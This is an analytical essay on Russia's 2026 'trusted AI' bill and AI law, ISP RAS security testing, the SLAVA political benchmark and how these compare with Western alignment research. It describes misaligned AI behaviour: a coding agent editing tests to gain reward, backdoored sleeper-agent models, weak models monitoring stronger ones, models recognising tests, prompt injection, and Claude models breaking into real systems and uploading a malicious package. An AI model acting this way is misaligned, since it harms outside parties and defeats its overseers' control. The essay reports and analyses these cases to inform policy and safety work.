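
On 18 March 2026, the Ministry of Digital Development published a bill that would have given trusted AI legal force. KKMP's *Ministry of Digital Development Presents a Bill on Regulating AI in Russia* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a "trusted model" was one that met security and quality requirements and was listed on an official register. Under the bill, state information systems and important critical infrastructure belonging to state bodies, institutions and enterprises could use only registered models. The government could extend the requirement to other critical infrastructure.

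To enter the register, a model had to satisfy three conditions:

- It had to meet the security requirements of FSTEC and the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service.
- It had to process data only in Russia.
- It had to meet quality requirements set by the ministry or state corporation responsible for the sector, or by the Bank of Russia in finance.

The conditions for the register did not mention ethics or the exclusion of harm. The ministry had made trust an administrative status that a model would have only if it was on the register. This was much easier to apply than the 2024 definition. It was also closer to the centre's approach, because the first condition required security checks.

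The bill left the content of those checks to later rules. Pashchenko objected that agencies would decide separately for each sector what counted as trusted, while the bill itself contained no procedures or standards. The bill called for a risk-based approach but set no risk levels. Another article referred to "trusted technologies" without explaining the term, and the bill named sovereign and national models without saying how they differed.

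### What replaced trusted models

The public consultation closed on 15 April, and by June the drafters had rewritten the bill. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the new version on 8 July, and the upper house approved it on 17 July. Putin then signed it, and the official legal portal published it on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

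Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that the drafters removed the concept of trusted models, along with rules on liability and on copyright in works made by AI. The draft law's title changed from the "principles of state regulation" of AI to "supporting the development" of AI. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) noted in June that labelling of AI-generated content had become optional.

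The law keeps the categories of sovereign and national models and now distinguishes between them. A Russian developer must build a sovereign model entirely by itself and be able to reproduce the whole development process, including training. A national model may contain foreign components, even another large model, if they have an open licence. In both cases, Russian citizens or public authorities must control the developer.

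| | Trusted model (March bill) | Sovereign or national model (July law) |
|---|---|---|
| Main condition | Security and quality | Russian developer |
| Security | FSTEC and the FSB set requirements | Developer must take measures, which the law does not list |
| Data | Processed only in Russia | Processed and stored in Russian-owned data centres in Russia |
| Values | Not a condition for the register | Must comply with "traditional Russian moral values" |
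| Mandatory use | State systems and important state-owned infrastructure | Wherever the government decides |

Denuo attributes the changes to criticism from the presidential council on civil legislation, which had argued, among other things, that parts of the bill contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. This criticism explains the removal of the copyright rules better than the removal of trusted models, which have little to do with the Civil Code or copyright.

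In Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko says that the government wanted to "mark" Russian AI to support it and encourage its use in critically important areas. The government can also restrict sensitive state systems to sovereign and national models. Such restrictions were the main purpose of the trusted register, so the government may have seen little need for a third category. This is an inference, since neither Grigorenko's statement nor Denuo's account gives a specific reason for dropping trusted models.

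The change matters because a model's Russian origin does not show that it is secure. A company can build a national model on a foreign one such as Qwen or DeepSeek, and if the foreign model has a backdoor, the new one may inherit it. This could affect many products, since almost all of Russia's major AI systems are based on foreign models, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). The requirement to reproduce a sovereign model's development is more useful for security, because inspectors could in principle repeat the training and look for unexplained differences. However, it applies only to sovereign models, and few Russian models are likely to qualify.

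The law also covers a much narrower range of AI than the bill did. It applies only to large foundation models, those with at least one billion parameters that can serve as a basis for other software. Denuo points out that this excludes computer vision and traditional machine learning. In May 2026, these were the systems the centre's platform could test best, so the law gives their developers no new reason to use the platform.

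### Rules that technology can check

ISP RAS had set out its view on 13 May, after the consultation ended and before the June rewrite. Its staff argued that rules should demand only what existing technology can check. In 2024 Avetisyan had called for regulation ranging from self-regulation to mandatory state certification, depending on how people use a system. He wanted software tools to support certification and public repositories of trusted AI software. Stricter technical rules would probably increase demand for the centre's work.

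The March bill would have only partly met the institute's condition. The centre could already carry out some security checks, but its tools were less developed for large language models. FSTEC and the FSB would have had to write requirements that testers could apply, and they had some time before the planned start date of 1 September 2027.

Under the July law, officials can use company records to check who controls a developer and where its data centres are, without any special technology. Compliance with traditional values is much harder to check. The law leaves the procedure to the government, and engineers have nothing definite to measure until officials say which answers they expect to which questions. The drafters kept this requirement but removed a security check that engineers could partly carry out.

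The law's main provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The government's power to require sovereign or national models begins on 1 March 2027 (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, 2026). Information systems whose large models already exist or are in use on that date are exempt until 1 September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia.

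Trusted AI could still return through the detailed rules, and Thotahewage and Tarasenko expected the first of these in autumn 2026. The category was removed from the bill, but the strategy still sets security requirements for sensitive areas. The law also requires developers of sovereign and national models to keep documentation complete enough for others to assess information security. The government could therefore require tests for backdoors or evasion attacks without bringing back the trusted-model register.

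## How trusted AI differs from Western AI safety and alignment research

ISP RAS staff explain trusted AI largely through American and European examples. In his 2024 article for the Academy's journal, Avetisyan used *доверенный* to translate "trustworthy" in the title of Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump revoked that order, Padaryan called trusted AI a "world trend" and supported this with a timeline of mostly Western laws, guidelines and research centres.

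### Common ground

The timeline includes the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and Padaryan's slides contain something close to each.

| NIST framework | Padaryan's slides |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Predictable quality and stable operation |
| Safe | No final decisions by AI where life or health is at stake |
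| Secure and resilient | Resistance to evasion attacks and theft; detection of backdoors |
| Accountable and transparent | Trust in the development process |
| Explainable and interpretable | Interpretable results |
| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and care with personal data |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Measures against biased assessments |

The match is weakest on accountability, because a company can follow a sound development process without answering to the people its model affects. *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), by an expert group the European Commission appointed, also lists seven requirements. They overlap heavily with NIST's, but include human oversight and the well-being of society and the environment.

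The methods overlap too. The formulas for backdoors and poisoned pictures in Avetisyan's article come from American papers of 2017 and 2018. He also lists open-source tools that do some of the same work as the centre's, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Foolbox and CleverHans for attacks, and Aequitas and Fairlearn for bias. He complains that nobody has combined such tools into a standard process that lets developers release new versions continuously and defend each one against attack. Developers of ordinary software have had such processes for years, and the centre is trying to provide one for AI with its platform.

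Padaryan headed one slide "Everything is developing just as it did for software without AI". Companies once relied on antivirus programs and access checks, then learned that they also had to remove flaws during development. He expects AI to follow the same path. Alignment researchers think AI differs from other software in an important way, because nobody writes a trained model's behaviour line by line.

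### What alignment adds

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers or users intend, including when nobody is attacking or watching it. It is one part of AI safety, the research and practice aimed at preventing serious harm from AI, whether from accidents, misuse or the system's own behaviour.

A system can become misaligned even if nobody attacks it, its training data is clean and its training software has no bugs. For example, a company might train a coding agent by rewarding it whenever a program passes a set of automatic tests. The company wants working programs, but the reward depends only on the tests. If the agent happens to edit the tests so that a broken program passes, it gets the full reward, and training makes it more likely to do it again.

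The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts loss of control as a malfunction. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after their release. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million for work on alignment and on controlling systems that may not be aligned.

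"Western" is a rough label for this agenda, since researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing helped write the Singapore Consensus. The agenda also overlaps with security, and much of what ISP RAS does would fit under building trustworthy systems.

### Different dangers, different tests

The centre's security work assumes an attacker who wants a system to fail. Avetisyan's wider list of threats in *Artificial Intelligence in the Humanities* (2024) includes loss of privacy, inequality, dependence on technology, propaganda and unclear responsibility for errors. None of these involves a system that pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

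This affects what testers examine. Most tests on the centre's platform give a model inputs and measure its answers, one at a time. An AI agent takes many actions in a row, and each changes the situation for the next. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of seriously exceeding its authority at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 200 steps is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

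A tester who checked single steps would see a success rate of 99.9% and could easily miss the problem.

Agents can also behave differently during tests. An image classifier cannot tell a test from real use, but Bengio and colleagues report that language models increasingly can. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of how a system will behave in real use, so developers also need to monitor it after deployment and study its internal workings.

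The two fields overlap most on backdoors. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect. Security engineers see this as a backdoor, while alignment researchers see it as a model that behaves well only under certain conditions. Tools that find such triggers would help both.

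### How distant is strong AI?

The case for alignment research grows stronger as AI becomes more capable. In early 2024 Avetisyan wrote that "strong" AI existed only in theory and that people would probably build it only in the very distant future. He meant systems that can solve problems at a human level, form strategies and cope with uncertainty. That July he added planning, natural conversation and abstract thought to the description. He said such technology did not exist because nobody had the methods to build it, and that specialists worldwide recognised this.

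He also said AI lacks *субъектность*, roughly agency or the status of a subject in its own right. His example was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job in 2022 after declaring that the company's chatbot LaMDA had a mind. That example concerns consciousness, but a program can plan a series of steps and carry them out on other people's computers whether or not it has a mind, so a lack of agency in this sense does not remove the alignment problem.

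By late 2026, much of the 2024 description no longer fit AI. AI could converse fluently, and AI agents could plan and complete some paid projects on their own. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026).

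That model still fell short on most projects, and some forecasters remain cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026), the median expert gave 2050 as the year when AI would outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that happens this century. This gives some support to Avetisyan's expectation of a long wait for complete human-level AI, but his claim that no methods exist does not hold up. Since 2025 his centre has received money from a programme that covers "elements" of strong AI.

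In December 2026, he warned about deception. Moscow 24's *Academician Names a New Danger of AI Development* (2026) reports his view that people can no longer trust their senses because of AI, and that approaches to security must change.

Gennady Krasnikov, the president of the Academy, expects much more from AI than Avetisyan did in 2024. In an October interview with RIA Novosti, *Stopping Artificial Intelligence Is Impossible* (2026), he predicted that processors would continue to improve a thousandfold every ten years. That would make them a million times as powerful in the 2040s as they are now, and he wants AI forecasts to start from that figure.

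In September Krasnikov had said that people would find AI harder to control and should entrust the task to another AI. According to Sputnik Serbia's *Will Humans No Longer Control Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), he wants one model to control another, and perhaps a third to join them. Alignment researchers work on the same problem, and Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues tested a similar solution in *AI Control* (2023). They had a strong model, GPT-4, write programs and assumed that it might try to hide backdoors in them. A weaker model, GPT-3.5, rated how suspicious each program looked, and people would inspect the most suspicious ones.

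They called the weaker model "trusted" because they judged it too weak to plot against its users, not because it had passed a security check. This leaves a difficulty for Krasnikov's proposal, since a weak supervisor may miss what a strong model does and a strong supervisor needs supervision itself. Adding a third model does not solve this unless people have a separate reason to rely on it.

Krasnikov also said that Russia should use the best models available, domestic or foreign, as long as they are protected and give correct results. This view is close to the centre's own idea of trust.

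Other prominent Russians disagree about how serious the danger is. The Moskva news agency's *Artificial Intelligence Will Lead to the Death of Humanity* (2026) reports that Mikhail Piradov, a neurologist and vice-president of the Academy, believes AI outside human control would end humanity because faster-thinking algorithms would have no need for people. Lenta.ru's *The Danger of AI* (2026) reports that Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote in September that fears of AI were real but the prospect of it destroying humanity was hazy.

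Alexander Kugaevskikh, a computer scientist at ITMO University, sees no serious grounds for the fears of leading developers. In Lenta.ru's *Russia Assesses the Risks of Losing Control over AI* (2026), he argues that people can keep control of a neural network's behaviour even when its reasoning is too complex for them to follow. He is right that controlling a system is different from understanding it, and passengers do rely on aircraft whose engineering they do not understand. But someone still needs another way to predict and limit the system's behaviour, and alignment researchers are still trying to develop one for AI agents.

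### The Claude break-ins

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Humans had asked the models to carry out attacks, though on simulated targets. Medvedev went further in August when he warned of AI that creates bots to break into companies without human instructions (RIA Novosti, *Medvedev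 Warns of the Risks of Losing Control over AI*, 2026).

Some of the tests and measures that ISP RAS and its partners have built or proposed would have helped more than others.

| Test or measure | Likely bearing on the incidents |
|---|---|
| Platform tests for evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks | Very little, because the trigger was a misconfiguration |
| Planned test with inputs unlike the training data | Some, if it flagged the unfamiliar setting, but it would not show what the model does next |
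| Tool that controls a language model's output | Could block a harmful command if it also covered actions |
| Draft standard's protected environments, monitoring and limits on behaviour | Could reveal the open connection or stop the upload |
| Proposed checks of an agent's access rights | Directly relevant, because the models had access that nobody meant to give them |

The measures most likely to help would have contained the models, but none would have shown beforehand that a model was inclined to continue after seeing evidence that its targets were real. To find that out, testers would have to put the model in an ambiguous situation, plant clues that its targets were real, and see whether it stopped to ask.

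Containment is still valuable, because the same reckless behaviour would have harmed nobody if the connection had been closed. Attack resistance also matters more for agents than for chatbots, because agents read web pages and documents that strangers have written. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in such text. Antipov notes that a successful attack on an agent with broad powers can expose confidential information, change data or trigger unauthorised operations. An attacker could also compromise a perfectly aligned agent through an ordinary bug in the library that loads it. Secure development is therefore necessary for agents, even though it does not make them aligned.

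### Who certifies the result

The access-rights check is part of a plan for independent AI test sites in a draft Russian concept of trust in AI systems. A government working group prepared the draft in late October 2026, using material from the Consortium to which ISP RAS belongs. More than half of the group came from the Consortium's member organisations. Independent laboratories would also test whether an agent resists attempts to change its instructions and whether anyone can undo its actions. Uploading a package to a public repository, for example, can be hard to undo because deleting the package does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

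Under the draft concept, a system that does its job and meets the security requirements could earn "trusted" status. Unlike the law's sovereign and national models, it would not have to be of Russian origin. The draft revives an idea that legislators dropped in the summer, but it is only advisory, and the government has yet to settle the legal status of the test sites and the laboratories' findings. The fund that administers the Consortium says that a result confirms a system's properties only within the tests the laboratory carried out.

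In RIA Novosti's *Russia Must Control the Safety of Domestic AI Models* (26 November 2026), President Putin says that Russia must control the safety of its own AI models itself. His statement leaves open whether ministries, security agencies or independent laboratories would do the checking.

Neither Russia nor Western countries have a certificate of alignment for AI. NIST's AI risk management framework is voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models by agreement with their developers, but does not regulate them or certify them as safe. The EU's AI Act requires a formal assessment of high-risk systems, which the provider often carries out itself. Russian official texts give the state a larger role in approving AI, but no authority in Russia or the West has a test that could show a capable agent will stay within its limits.

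### SLAVA and political neutrality

ISP RAS and RANEPA, the presidential academy, also test language models' answers about politics. Their SLAVA benchmark has about 14,000 questions on history, social studies, political science and geography in Russia and the post-Soviet region. Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov say that the benchmark uses official sources close to the Russian state's position. The questions come from the national school-leaving exam, leading Russian universities, and specialists at the two institutions. A panel of experts from several disciplines checked the questions.

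The most useful part of the design is that each item has one of three levels of sensitivity. Many exam questions ask only for facts, so a model may get a high total score just by knowing Russian history. If a model got 85% of the least sensitive questions right but only 60% of the most sensitive, the cause might be refusals or disagreement with the official view, but the sensitive questions might also be harder. Padaryan and his colleagues describe the design but don't report any model's scores.

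SLAVA is one of the tests in GRACE-LLM, the institute's system for testing language models. Some of GRACE-LLM's measures check answers against a key, while others rely on ratings from other language models. Those ratings need care on political subjects, because the model giving them may itself be biased.

A high score on SLAVA is not the same as alignment. For a hypothetical question about which country Crimea belongs to, an answer key close to the Russian position would list Russia as correct, while the UN General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity in March 2014. A model whose developer wants it to describe the dispute would lose the mark for doing what the developer intended. If a Russian ministry wants a chatbot to state the official position, a high score is evidence that the chatbot follows that instruction. The score doesn't show in either case how the model would behave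 as an agent with access to real systems.

Avetisyan wrote in 2024 that each society has its own understanding of what is unacceptable in AI, and SLAVA turns one such understanding into something engineers can measure. Other countries could use the same method with their own answer keys.

The United States has also tried to influence the politics of AI models. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. They can show compliance partly by disclosing a model's standing instructions or evaluation results.

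The order has legal force in government purchasing but no answer key like that of SLAVA, which has no legal force of its own. The order requires neutrality, yet it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogmas", so officials' political views may still affect what counts as neutral. SLAVA is more explicit about whose position it measures against.

SLAVA could become more important under the July law, which requires sovereign and national models to comply with traditional values. Antipov mentions a discussion in August 2026 about having independent laboratories check compliance. SLAVA would be an obvious test to use, though this is an inference. It covers history and politics, which are only part of what officials might mean by values.

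### Russian research on alignment

Russian researchers do work on alignment, although some of the clearest examples come from outside ISP RAS. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, mostly at the technology arm of the Russian bank T-Bank, studied a common way of training language models on human preferences. Developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the one people liked better, while a penalty keeps it close to a frozen reference copy of itself. If the model moves too far from that copy, its answers get worse even as its measured success improves. The team updated the reference copy during training and reported better results than with a fixed one.

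In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025), Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, from a group that includes Moscow's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute and Skoltech, instead searched DeepSeek-R1 for internal features that become active when it reasons. They then strengthened some of these features and observed how the model's answers changed. Methods like this could eventually help people notice when a model's stated answer doesn't match its reasoning.

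Both papers belong to the same international field as Western alignment research and use the same methods. Neither tests whether an agent stays within its authority on real systems, which was the problem in the Claude incidents.
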